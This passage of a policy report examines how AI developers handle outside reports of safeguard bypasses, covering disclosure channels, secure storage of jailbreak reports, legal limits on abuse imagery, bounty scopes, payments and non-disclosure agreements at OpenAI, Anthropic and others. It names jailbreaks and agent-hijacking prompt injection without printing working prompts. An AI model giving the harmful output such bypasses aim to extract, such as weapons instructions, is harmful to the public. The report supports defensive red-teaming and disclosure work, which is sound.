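A company should be able to handle reports of ordinary security flaws before it asks for bypasses, because real reports mix the two. The weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent were partly conventional software faults, and an outsider can't be expected to split such a finding between the right teams. If nobody at the company handles conventional flaws, that part of the report will go unaddressed. Ordinary reports are also better to practise on, because forgetting to acknowledge a report about the company's website is much less serious than forgetting one about nerve agents.

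Internal testing also comes before the invitation. The NCSC and AISI wanted developers to deal with the weaknesses they found in their own reviews before launching a programme. A careful developer will always know of some weakness it can't fully repair, so a workable version is to repair what it can and keep a dated list of the rest, with the owner's signature against each entry. When a company tells a reporter that it already knew about a bypass, the reporter has good reason to suspect that it is trying to avoid paying, and a dated entry is the only convincing evidence that it did know.

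Finally, the organisation needs an incident plan, with a contact who answers outside office hours. The guide includes a scenario in which the authorities tell a company that people have been spreading misinformation through its chatbot for six months. A bypass report can reveal similar misuse, so the plan has to state which reports count as incidents from the moment they arrive. A report of a jailbreak already circulating on a forum should count as one. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a short manual for organisations that have never taken reports before, reassures recipients that "You are not under attack, and this is not a cyber incident", which is sensible advice about a website flaw but would be bad advice about a jailbreak that is already spreading.

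Somebody also has to carry a phone at weekends and be able to reach the owner, though a small company doesn't need a night shift. The toolkit's sample policy promises a response within 5 working days and aims to triage a report within 10, so a report sent on a Friday evening could wait a week for a reply. The government's letter about Fable 5 came at the end of a Friday.

The table compares these foundations with the UK code.

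| Foundation | What the UK code asks for | What it leaves open for bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | No such person; the duties fall on organisations | Who may withdraw a model |
| Inventory | Required, including how the assets connect | Whether filters count as assets |
| Record of changes to system prompts | Recommended, though the code requires a general audit trail that includes prompts | How long to keep it |
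| Logs of system and user actions | Required of System Operators | How a developer gets to search them |
| Channel for security flaws | Required, as a published disclosure policy | Whether a bypass is a security flaw |
| Internal testing | Required before release; independent testers recommended | Whether the tests have to include safeguards |
| Incident plan | Required, and the organisation has to test it | Who answers at night |

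### What the standards cover, and where they stop

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a European Standard in December 2025, as was always intended. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording, so the gaps in the table apply to it as well. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

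The largest gap is in the requirement for a disclosure policy. Both documents define an adversarial attack as an attempt to use specially crafted inputs to manipulate a model into errors or unintended outcomes. A jailbreak easily fits that definition, and both documents require developers to build systems that withstand such attacks. Both also define guardrails, which are much the same as safeguards, and call for developers to document them. But the disclosure policy is for "vulnerabilities", which neither document defines. Cattell and colleagues showed that the usual definition fits poorly when a model gives a harmful answer. A company could exclude jailbreaks from its disclosure policy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Google DeepMind and Meta do, and still claim to comply with the requirement.

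The guide does describe a way to report bad outputs, but only for a company's own employees. It suggests a reporting template for chatbot risks such as leaks of sensitive data or inappropriate responses, and a central register where staff at a large model company can record unexpected outputs. A developer could easily extend this register to outsiders. The UK government also tells organisations to read the AI code as an addendum to its *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), so a company can't treat the AI code as a complete security programme.

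Two older international standards cover the handling of reports in more depth. ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers how a company receives reports and publishes information about fixes. In the NCSC's summary, a disclosure policy under this standard should at least explain how to get in touch, how to do so securely, what to put in a report, what the reporter can expect to happen, and which kinds of testing are in scope. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2019, covers the company's internal work in between, from investigating and confirming a report to developing and releasing a fix. Their sequence of steps is sound for a bypass team, but both standards predate ChatGPT and don't explain how to handle a fault that has no patch or a report that is dangerous to read.

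Much of the NCSC's toolkit also applies to reports of AI safeguard failures. It recommends a secure web form, which protects reports better than ordinary email and can require certain fields. The form should accept anonymous reports and automatically give each one a reference number. Staff mark each open report as new or triaged. When they close it, they record whether they fixed the fault, already knew about it, found the information useful but not worth acting on, or rejected the report as spam or out of scope. These statuses are enough to keep reports from getting lost. The toolkit also contains ready-made response plans for the two kinds of flaw that people report to the NCSC most often, and a developer could usefully write similar plans for the most common bypasses of its own safeguards.

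The toolkit's approach to proof does not carry over to AI safeguards. Its sample policy asks reporters to demonstrate a flaw with a "benign, non-destructive" proof, and its form invites screenshots and videos. A reporter can prove a website flaw by making a harmless message pop up on the page, but the most convincing proof that a safeguard against weapons advice has failed is the advice itself. A developer that copied the form unchanged would be asking strangers to upload instructions for chemical weapons. It is safer to ask for the prompt and a redacted extract, which is roughly what Barton-Cooper sent xAI, and to have a few authorised staff produce the full answer on the company's own machines if they need it.

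The simplest of the standards is security.txt, a text file that a company puts in a fixed place on its website so that outsiders know whom to tell. It gives a contact, a link to the disclosure policy and an expiry date, and can also link to an encryption key. The NCSC recommends setting the expiry date less than a year ahead, so that somebody has to check the details regularly. The file solves only the problem of finding a contact. It has no field for the kind of report a contact accepts, so the linked policy has to explain where to send reports of bypasses. It also might not have helped Dave Kuszmar, who knew of OpenAI's contractor for security reports but didn't trust a third party with "Time Bandit".

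### The HackerOne employee

A case at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, supports Kuszmar's caution about third parties. In the spring of 2022, a HackerOne employee was triaging the reports that researchers sent to its customers. The employee copied reports and reported the same flaws to the same customers outside the platform, under the name "rzlr", to collect bounties for other people's discoveries.

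The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June 2022 and approached seven customers, according to The Stack. On 22 June one of them told HackerOne about a suspicious message, sent outside the platform, that described a flaw a researcher had already reported. Two people often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne told customers that it identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, according to The Hacker News (2022). It also locked the employee's laptop remotely and traced payments to link a false account to the employee, according to Makologics, which reposted an account of the case. HackerOne dismissed the employee on 30 June and disclosed the case publicly the next day.

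Nobody is known to have used the stolen flaws in an attack. TechTarget pointed out that the case could still shake confidence in disclosure, which depends on researchers trusting that their reports will stay confidential. HackerOne appears to have acted fairly quickly and openly, but the account of the incident, including the 24 hours, comes from HackerOne itself.

Encryption would not have prevented the theft, because the employee needed to read reports to do the job. No internal alarm set off the investigation. It began after a customer noticed that it had received the same flaw twice, a detail that PortSwigger's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain* also emphasises. The thief was caught because the scheme involved sending the stolen reports back to the affected customers. An employee who copied a jailbreak and sold it to a criminal would send no duplicate,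 and the developer might never learn of the theft.

### Keeping the reports safe

A store of working bypasses is worth stealing, and reports need protection before they reach it. Reporters need an encrypted way to send them, using either a secure form or the company's published encryption key. Ordinary email leaves copies in the sender's outbox, in the company's mail system and on the phones of everyone on the distribution list.

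Inside the company, the main safeguard is to limit who can access the reports and record what they do. The guide has no advice specific to bypass reports, but its rules for confidential training data fit them well. Under those rules, only people who need access for their work get it, and they must log in with more than a password. The system logs each time someone opens a file and raises an alert when someone repeatedly fails to gain access or downloads an unusual amount. HackerOne's case suggests that someone outside the triage team should also review regularly who has opened which reports, without waiting for an alert, and ask any analyst who has been reading about models outside their work to explain why.

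When a report describes a bypass, the issue tracker should hold the report's reference number and severity, and the text should be kept elsewhere. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's published procedure for bounty reports, has staff copy each valid report into an issue, label it and notify the relevant team. That is right for most bugs, but it would expose a bypass to everyone who can search the tracker. GitLab already makes similar exceptions for reports that expose passwords or personal data.

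A developer can reduce the number of people who see anything dangerous by storing the method used to bypass the safeguard separately from the harmful output. For example, the engineer who repairs the safeguard needs the prompt but not the nerve agent recipe it produced, while the specialist who assesses the recipe rarely needs to know how the reporter obtained it.

This separation offers less protection than it seems to, though, because anyone with the prompt and access to the model can reproduce the output. The prompt is therefore more valuable to a thief than the output before the repair. After a successful repair, the output is more valuable, at least if the prompt doesn't work on a competitor's model.

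The developer needs to keep the prompt for as long as it tests whether the bypass has come back. It also needs a permanent record of when the report arrived, which model it concerned, what grade it received and who assigned it. It rarely needs the harmful output once a qualified person has judged it and the reporter has accepted the result. A short limit on keeping that output, with an exception for disputes and legal claims, would remove the most dangerous material first. The UK code sets no such limit.

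A company should decide how long it will keep evidence before the first report arrives. If it starts deleting evidence only after an embarrassing report, people will doubt that the deletion was routine. Fear of lawsuits may also tempt it to record as little as possible. Developers do worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, though it later withdrew from that position after a public backlash. A fixed schedule at least means that the people a record could harm don't decide whether to keep it.

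Specialists need to review any text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). A security analyst usually can't tell a working synthesis from a plausible but wrong one, and trying to do so exposes the analyst to knowledge that the company wants few people to have. The developer should have vetted specialists on staff or under contract before the first report arrives. If it starts looking for a chemist afterwards, it will either wait weeks for a judgement or send the text to an employee's acquaintance who hasn't been vetted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to take over this work for the whole industry, with outside specialists checking outputs that seem serious. Companies would then not have to find their own chemists, but every company's most serious reports would be held in one place.

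### Illegal images

The law leaves a company fairly free to decide how to store most dangerous material, but creating or possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even for a well-meaning researcher or the company that receives the report.

In the UK, the law has prevented even AI developers from testing whether their own models would make child sexual abuse images, because they risked criminal liability, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. The UK government said developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or check that a repair had worked. In November 2025 it tabled an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The amendment would let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images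 at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove these images from the internet, as candidates for authorisation. The Foundation's count of reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, by the minister responsible (Hanson, 2025), adds that authorised bodies could also test for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

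This defence depends on regulations and on ministers having authorised the particular tester, so a company has to confirm both before any of its staff try to produce such an image. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the testers' task as checking models before release, which is quite different from a member of the public probing a chatbot at home. In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked its section on abuse image-generators as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

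US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images. It allows a narrow defence for a person who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. That defence may protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but it would not protect a company that collected such images as evidence for bounty claims.

A bypass programme should therefore tell reporters not to try to generate these images and never to send one. If someone generates one by accident, the programme can accept a written description with the date and model version, through a form that refuses image files. Some people will ignore these instructions, so staff need to know in advance that they must not forward the file or save a copy, and which lawyer to call. If the company waits until an image arrives to work this out, it will possess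 the image while it decides.

### Is the precondition right?

These requirements are a lot to ask of a company before it may accept outside reports, even to prevent the mishandling that worried the NCSC and AISI.

Inviting reports leads people to write prompts and extract dangerous answers that would not otherwise exist, and it gathers the results in one place. If that place is insecure, the invitation makes the world less safe. The invitation also implies a promise to handle reports properly. If the company breaks that promise, reporters may go to the press or post on X, or may decline to help the next company that asks.

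The objection is that an imperfect mailbox is better than none, because people find bypasses whether or not anyone invites them to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Not having a mailbox affects only the people who would have used it. Some of them publish what they find, and Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

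The NCSC's own toolkit supports the objection. It gives two reasons for accepting reports of ordinary flaws: adversaries may find the same flaws, and people with nowhere to report may publish. Both hold for bypasses. The toolkit is also meant for organisations of all sizes, covers only the essentials for getting started, and says nothing about reaching maturity first. Bypass reports are more dangerous to store and harder to act on, so they need more care, but that is not much of a reason to have no address for them. A company that would rather not know about its bypasses can also use the precondition to avoid reports for years, since the accounts of the advice give no deadline for being ready.

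The two sides are partly talking about different activities. A company receives reports when it gives people who already have a bypass somewhere to send it. It solicits reports when it asks people to look for bypasses, and some companies also pay for them. Receiving a report adds little danger, because the bypass exists whether or not the company hears of it. Soliciting reports leads people to create new bypasses and new dangerous text. Payment attracts people who would not otherwise have looked, including some who will dispute every rejection. The thief at HackerOne was after bounty money.

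The precondition makes good sense for soliciting reports and for paying for them. A company that asks strangers to attack its model should already have the inventory, the logs, the internal tests and the specialists, because it can wait to start until it has them. But an unsolicited report can arrive at any time, so anyone with a model in public use needs a smaller set of things now: a secure form that gives each report a number, restricted storage, somebody who reads what comes in, and an owner that person can reach at a weekend. A small company could arrange most of this within a few weeks.

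The one thing an organisation can't leave out is somebody who reads what comes in. An unread mailbox may well be worse than none, since it receives reports that might have gone elsewhere. Kuszmar, who never reached anyone at OpenAI, went to CERT/CC. A researcher who has written to an official address and received an automated reply may wait for months, believing that the company is working on the problem. *Recommendation*, a forum post that proposed bug bounties for machine-learning systems, included a monitored contact in its short list of basics for this reason. Its author wondered whether the buttons that companies provide for reporting terrible outputs do anything.

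Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting channels. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form to report unlawful content. The researchers received no acknowledgement after using the button and had no way to track the report. Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Users can complain about a single answer through either channel, but neither has a place to explain a method of bypassing safeguards.

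None of this evidence is strong. Nobody seems to have compared what happens to bypasses at companies with and without these foundations, so both sides rely on a handful of cases and on analogy with software. The HackerOne case supports each side a little. It shows that a store of reports can leak, as the agencies fear. But the leak happened at a company whose whole business was handling reports, so a developer that waits until it can rule out a leak will never invite reports.

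Google says it has no disclosure programme because jailbreaks are hard to fix. That is a fair reason not to pay people to look for more of them, but it doesn't explain why someone who already has one should get no reply.

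## Who may report what, and on what terms?

Someone who has found a bypass wants to know whether the company will accept a report of it and whether sending one could get them into trouble, since finding a bypass usually breaks the product's terms of use. Few companies publish rules that answer either question.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies treat such reports by collecting the disclosure policies of 264 vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file, checked the main bug bounty platforms and searched the web. They found no disclosure channel for 96 vendors (36%). The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 48 vendors (18% of the full sample) mentioned AI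 risks. Among companies that train their own models, about half mentioned AI risks and only 8% had no channel.

The figures for particular kinds of flaw rest on far fewer policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of the 11 policies that mention them (27%), and prompt injection in 10 of 14 (71%). If one company changed its position, the jailbreak figure would move by nine percentage points. The three vendors that accept jailbreak reports make up about 1% of the full sample.

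Policies probably accept reports of prompt injection more often than reports of jailbreaks because prompt injection has a victim security teams recognise, the customer whose assistant a stranger has hijacked. Google gave the lack of such a victim as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, writing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". It added that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The session argument is fair when a jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, but it fails when the output is a nerve agent recipe, which endangers people outside the session. The feasibility argument would also exclude prompt injection, which nobody has fully solved either, yet most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept it.

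Other vendors told reporters that the model was behaving as expected, that the flaw had no measurable security impact, or, in Meta's case, that such results "cannot consistently be reproduced". Meta's objection is a reason to ask reporters how often a bypass works, but it is a poor reason to reject reports of one that works every time.

Piao and colleagues also sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors (17%) proactive because these explain how they treat AI flaws, and 115 (44%) silent because their policies don't address AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were restrictive, but only 7 of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, which may reflect a young company's disorganisation more than hostility. Google and Meta count as proactive, and specifically as "active supporters", because they describe what they will and won't accept, even though they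 reject jailbreak reports. Silent vendors can still act on reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

The study covers what companies publish, and a company may treat reporters better or worse than its policy suggests. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope the researchers couldn't see. The researchers may also have missed some contact addresses, though a reporter would probably have missed them too. Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened new programmes.

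### The terms on offer in 2026

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws. These include prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, and agents that do harmful things on their own. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI said it would run occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into a standing private programme.

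So no programme clearly covers a universal jailbreak that gets OpenAI's model to help with hacking. The closest provision is a clause in the Safety Bug Bounty under which OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which few jailbreaks have.

Anthropic has more routes, with very different terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays vetted participants for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where people outside the program can report the same kind of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak is therefore too strong for Anthropic, at least for biology. Whether the form is safe may still be arguable, because it runs on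 Google Forms, so another AI developer hosts whatever the reporter types. Kuszmar, who distrusted third parties, might have objected to that.

After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing an NDA. For everything else, Anthropic gives an email address in the policy of its ordinary bug bounty, which excludes jailbreaks.

The table sets out the terms published by August 2026.

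| Programme | Scope | Entry | Pay | Confidentiality | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking and other AI misuse; no jailbreaks | Public | Rewards, no amounts announced | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI, biology programme | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology challenge | Application | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA | None for findings, on the wording of April 2026 |
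| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Application | Up to $35,000 | NDA, including fixed jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of one model | Anyone | None | No NDA | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
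| Google | Jailbreaks excluded | Feedback button or legal form | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | No route for jailbreaks | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| xAI | Model behaviour excluded from its bounty | Separate email address | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's two main programmes differ on pay and publication. A biology tester can earn $35,000 but has to keep the findings secret, while a cyber tester is unpaid but can eventually publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic needed to look credible on cyber reports after the government had shut its model down. They may be right about the motive, but Anthropic also has a better reason for secrecy in biology, since defenders can patch software against a published attack but have no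 equivalent way to protect people from a published pathogen.

### Writing a scope that a stranger can apply

A scope is clear enough when someone who has never spoken to the company can tell from it whether their finding qualifies. "Report any harmful jailbreak" is too vague, because the reporter and the analyst will have different ideas of harm and will discover this only after the reporter has done the work.

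OpenAI's biology challenges show how a company can remove most of the ambiguity about what counts. In the first, which OpenAI (2025) opened in July 2025, a participant had to find one prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions from a clean chat. A month later, for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added that the prompt must not set off its moderation system. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions instead of ten. A participant can check nearly all of these conditions alone, though whether an answer is good enough to count is still open to dispute.

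OpenAI accepts a prompt injection report only if the attack works at least half the time. It also gave examples of reports it doesn't want, such as jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Such examples are easy to write and probably prevent more disputes than a longer definition of what qualifies would.

For Fable 5, Anthropic instead listed what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk work falls in between, and much of it is within the safety margin.

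From this list, an outsider can tell that ransomware written by Fable 5 is worth reporting and that a debugged web page isn't. The list is less useful when the model has found a software vulnerability, which was the issue in the argument over Amazon's report. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same one, and as low-risk if they could. To tell which applies, the reporter has to try several rival models, and the answer can change when a competitor releases a better one.

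#### A worked example

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples forbids its chatbot to recommend particular investments. The first draft of its scope invites reports of "any prompt that makes the chatbot give inappropriate financial advice". If a customer gets the chatbot to say that paying off a credit card is usually wise before investing, the bank's own staff could disagree about whether that advice is inappropriate.

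A better draft would go like this:

- **Target.** The chatbot on the bank's public website, used without logging in. The phone app is out of scope.
- **Forbidden result.** The chatbot tells the user to buy, sell or keep a named share or fund. It counts even in a story or a hypothetical, because a customer could act on it.
- **Success.** One opening message, pasted into a new conversation, produces the forbidden result for at least four of the five questions listed below, in at least five of ten attempts at each.
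- **Not a success.** General information about how shares work, or a name that the user supplied and the chatbot only repeated.
- **Stopping point.** Stop when the test is met, and never use another customer's account or data.

Three people try it. The first spends forty messages getting the chatbot to say that index funds are popular, and can tell without asking that this fails. The second has an opening message that gets the chatbot to recommend a named fund for all five questions in seven out of ten attempts, and can tell that this succeeds. The third has a message that works every time, but for only two of the five questions.

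The third report does not meet the threshold, but the bank should still want it. The bank should therefore use the threshold to decide which reports to pay for, and the definition of the forbidden result to decide which to read. A company that uses one standard for both will either pay for trivial findings or turn away useful ones.

The bank can easily test the draft by giving it to a few employees from another department, along with some sample conversations, and asking which conversations count. The wording needs work wherever their answers differ from the analysts'.

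The bank can publish its five questions because they are harmless. A developer can't do that with questions about pathogens, so both OpenAI and Anthropic show theirs only to people they have accepted. An outsider using Anthropic's public form has to guess what would count, and can confirm the guess only by extracting something dangerous. A developer could publish a stand-in, a harmless subject that it guards with the same kind of classifier, and let outsiders demonstrate their technique on that. This would prove less than a real test, because AISI found biological misuse among the best-defended areas and a technique that beats the stand-in may well fail there. But the developer could use the results to decide which reporters to invite for a proper test.

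### Open or vetted entry

An open programme lets anyone take part, while a vetted one admits people after an application. The best data on the choice comes from ordinary software. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analysed more than 480,000 submissions made to Bugcrowd programmes between 2012 and mid-2021. Submissions to private programmes were more likely to reveal something new and less likely to be duplicates or rejected. But interest in a private programme declined over time as its members ran out of ideas or moved on.

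In the data, 86 programmes switched from private to public. The switch brought a surge of new researchers and reports. Activity then fell faster than in other public programmes, but remained higher than it had been before the switch. Programmes that were older when they switched gained more. This supports starting with a small, chosen group and opening to the public once few new reports come in.

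It is uncertain how far the better results from private programmes carry over to bypasses. The data ends before ChatGPT existed, and the results partly reflect who got in, because companies invite people to these programmes based on their record. Security researchers have public records of the flaws they have found, but people who are good at jailbreaking often don't. They may also have no employer to name when OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, so someone like the student with the universal paragraph would look like a weak applicant.

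Vetting is more justified for safeguard bypasses than for software flaws. A biology bounty gives participants a list of dangerous questions and an incentive to get them answered, so the developer has good reason to learn who they are before sending the list.

That reason applies only when a company solicits bypasses, so the sensible arrangement is to accept unsolicited reports from anyone and vet the people the company asks to look. Anthropic is close to this for biology, where it has both a public form and a bounty. OpenAI's biology programme takes applications all year, which answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about bounties that open for only a month or two. But people it rejects have no form comparable to Anthropic's.

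Even an open programme usually excludes some people. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic presumes good faith only from people who aren't on US sanctions lists and don't live in a sanctioned country. Sanctions may well prevent a company from paying a researcher in Tehran, but they are a weak reason not to read that researcher's report of a nerve agent jailbreak. A company could say in its policy that it reads reports from anywhere, even if it can't pay for them all.

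#### More access for trusted testers

Vetted testers often get access the public doesn't. Anthropic gives bounty participants free use of a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts. In earlier rounds, it also let participants attack safeguards before release. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered this in 2024, and Anthropic did so again with new classifiers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A bypass found before release does much less harm because no customer has been exposed to it.

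Some testers also need a model with the safeguards removed. Without one, they can't tell whether a jailbroken answer is weak because the safeguard damaged it or because the model lacks knowledge of the subject. Anthropic gives some users models without its classifiers, after checking by hand whether their organisation is legitimate and complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its information.

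The more access an outside tester has, the more can be stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. Some testers can only ask questions and read answers, some can see part of a model's inner workings, and some can inspect everything. The report identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that persists. Its remedies include giving each tester the least access the job requires and ending that access on a fixed date. A bypass programme seldom needs to offer more than the first level, since an ordinary attacker can only ask questions and read answers.

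Developers also relax safeguards for people who aren't testing the safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, security professionals can apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks on hacking-related work. Individuals can get only the lowest level, and may have to show government photo identification and take a live selfie. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for the highest level, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids.

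Anthropic's looser safeguards for verified users could make a bypass programme's work easier, because defenders with legitimate access have less need to jailbreak the model. The looser safeguards can also make reports harder to interpret, because when a verified user extracts an exploit, they may have worked as intended. The reporting form should therefore include a field for account type, and verified users should repeat the test on an ordinary account before reporting a bypass.

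### What payment changes

Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet round and $35,000 in 2026. OpenAI doubled its biology prize from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026.

A jailbreak contest gives a company cheap labour. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level contest in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, which averages about $160 across all participants. One of the four had what HackerOne calls a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, so somebody had to judge how universal it was, even though the contest had numbered levels.

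Participants have poor odds of being paid. Zrahia and colleagues found that only 18.5% of submissions to paying programmes on Bugcrowd earned any money, and that the top 100 users took 44% of the rewards. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later reporters get nothing for their work. The size of a prize may therefore be a poor guide to what a tester can expect to earn. A tester with a one-in-four chance at OpenAI's $50,000 could expect $12,500, which is less than FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum for jailbreaking the best-defended models.

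Payment also gives both sides something to dispute. Anthropic pays for "novel" jailbreaks and decides at its sole discretion whether one reveals enough harmful information. Participants can't see other submissions, so they can't check whether a jailbreak was novel. In ordinary software bounties, a company can point to the earlier report and the line of code that both reports describe. Jailbreaks are harder to compare because their wording doesn't reliably show whether they exploit the same weakness, and the company that makes this judgment also pays the bounty.

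Without payment, though, a programme relies on people who have the time and the goodwill. That may be enough to bring in bypasses people have already found, but it is unlikely to get anyone to spend weeks attacking a well-defended biology classifier, which is the work a developer most needs from outsiders. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 33 vendors published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more for most grades and four paid less, but none offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional one.

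A company that does pay can avoid some of the disputes by promising smaller sums for partial success, as OpenAI does, and by telling rejected reporters the date of the earlier report or which part of the scope their submission didn't meet. It should also let them take their findings elsewhere, which the NDAs now tend to prevent.

### Non-disclosure agreements

An NDA is meant to stop participants from disclosing a bypass before the developer repairs it. Until then, anyone who learns of the bypass can use it, and a participant who posts it on X for attention, or out of annoyance at a rejection, could help someone make a weapon. Participants also see the test questions and learn how the classifiers behave. The developer wants to keep both secret for longer than any one bypass, because the questions are hard to replace and will be useless once everyone has prepared for them. Barton-Cooper and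 Gleave criticise these contracts but accept that early disclosure is a serious risk.

They object that the contracts cover far more than that risk. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither has a published end date. A traditional software embargo, by contrast, had an end date, and until then the finder could still privately warn others who were affected.

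The restriction on warning others is the hardest to defend. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty might find a jailbreak that also works on competitors' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether the participant may tell those competitors. Yet in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers who find an ordinary security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company, and promises never to restrict such reports. A researcher who finds a way to extract pathogen instructions has to ask permission before warning other companies. Anthropic may give that permission readily, but its published terms don't oblige it to.

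Anthropic's bounty terms also let the company indefinitely store, share or publish whatever participants submit, while participants may reveal little more than that they took part. A developer can therefore announce that its safeguards survived a bounty, and the people who know how close they came to failing can't reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the contracts protect the companies' reputations more than the public. That goes a little far, because a fixed jailbreak can still work on another developer's model, and somebody may adapt it to work on the original again. Those risks are a good reason to keep the exact prompt private after a repair, but there is no equally good reason to hide that the bypass existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took.

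The contracts can also deter people from reporting. Users of the forum Hacker News objected to the GPT-5.5 biology bounty because a participant who signs and then has a submission rejected isn't paid and still can't talk about it. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. A company can't easily measure how many reports it loses this way, since the people who decline to sign don't appear in its figures.

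Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower contract that would cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the bypass or a set period had passed. They could tell government bodies and any other developer whose models were affected at any time.

Allowing publication in general terms after a set period is clearly better than indefinite silence, but the rule would need careful drafting. "General terms" is hard to define for a jailbreak, because a skilled person may need only a sentence about the method to reproduce it. The set period is even harder to get right. In software, a deadline pushes the maker to issue a patch, which users can install. If the developer hasn't fixed a biology jailbreak when the period ends, publication may add some pressure, but it will also help attackers find the weakness. A longer period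 for the most serious bypasses, which the developer could extend only by giving reasons to someone independent, would keep pressure on the developer without revealing the method.

The exception for governments may meet the most resistance, because other developers will have noticed what happened to Fable 5. But a contract that keeps a serious weapons jailbreak from the authorities would be very hard to defend in public afterwards.

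Dropping the NDA doesn't by itself give reporters a right to publish. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. But it asks researchers to reveal nothing until they have its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. A slow or reluctant company could use such a clause to keep researchers as silent as an NDA would. A default publication date would prevent this, even if it fell well after the 45 days that CERT/CC waited in the "Time Bandit" case.

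### Safe harbour

Testing a safeguard nearly always means asking for something that the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer can close the tester's account for that, and might sue for breach of contract. Its automated systems for catching malicious users can't easily distinguish a researcher asking about nerve agents from a terrorist doing the same. A researcher who loses an account may also lose the evidence, and perhaps the tool they use for the rest of their work.

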